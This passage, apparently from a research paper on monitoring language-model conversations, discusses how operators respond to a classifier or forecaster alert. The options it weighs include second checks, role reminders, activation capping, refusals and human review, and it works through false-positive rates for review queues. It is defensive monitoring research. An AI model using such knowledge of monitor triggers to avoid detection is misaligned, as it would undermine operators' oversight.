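A forecaster's alert can trigger a slower, more careful check. Akpinar and colleagues detect risky replies in a similar way, using a small classifier that selects which ones to send to a language model. On WildChat, this reduced calls to the language model by 97.1%. An alert could also lead the operator to sample several possible next replies, which would take too much compute to do at every turn.

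The operator could also take other small steps that act on the model without interrupting the user. The model could double-check its answer before showing it, or the operator could add a temporary reminder of its role, like the specific corrections that worked well in the ADHD role-play experiment. An operator with access to the activations could wait for an alert before applying activation capping. Each of these needs testing on harmless conversations, since a model like GLM might replace a good answer with a bad one. However, they reveal less to an attacker about what triggered the alert than a refusal would.

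Refusing to continue, suspending an account or sending the conversation to a human reviewer has much greater drawbacks. Ending every conversation at RECAST's first alert, as Lin and colleagues did in their live tests, would cut off about one in eight harmless conversations, given its measured false positive rate.

A second automated check makes human review more practical. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a million conversations would then produce about 6,900 alerts for people to review instead of nearly 124,000. About one in nine of those alerts would be correct. That might be acceptable for choosing which conversations to read, but it would be far too low for suspending accounts automatically.
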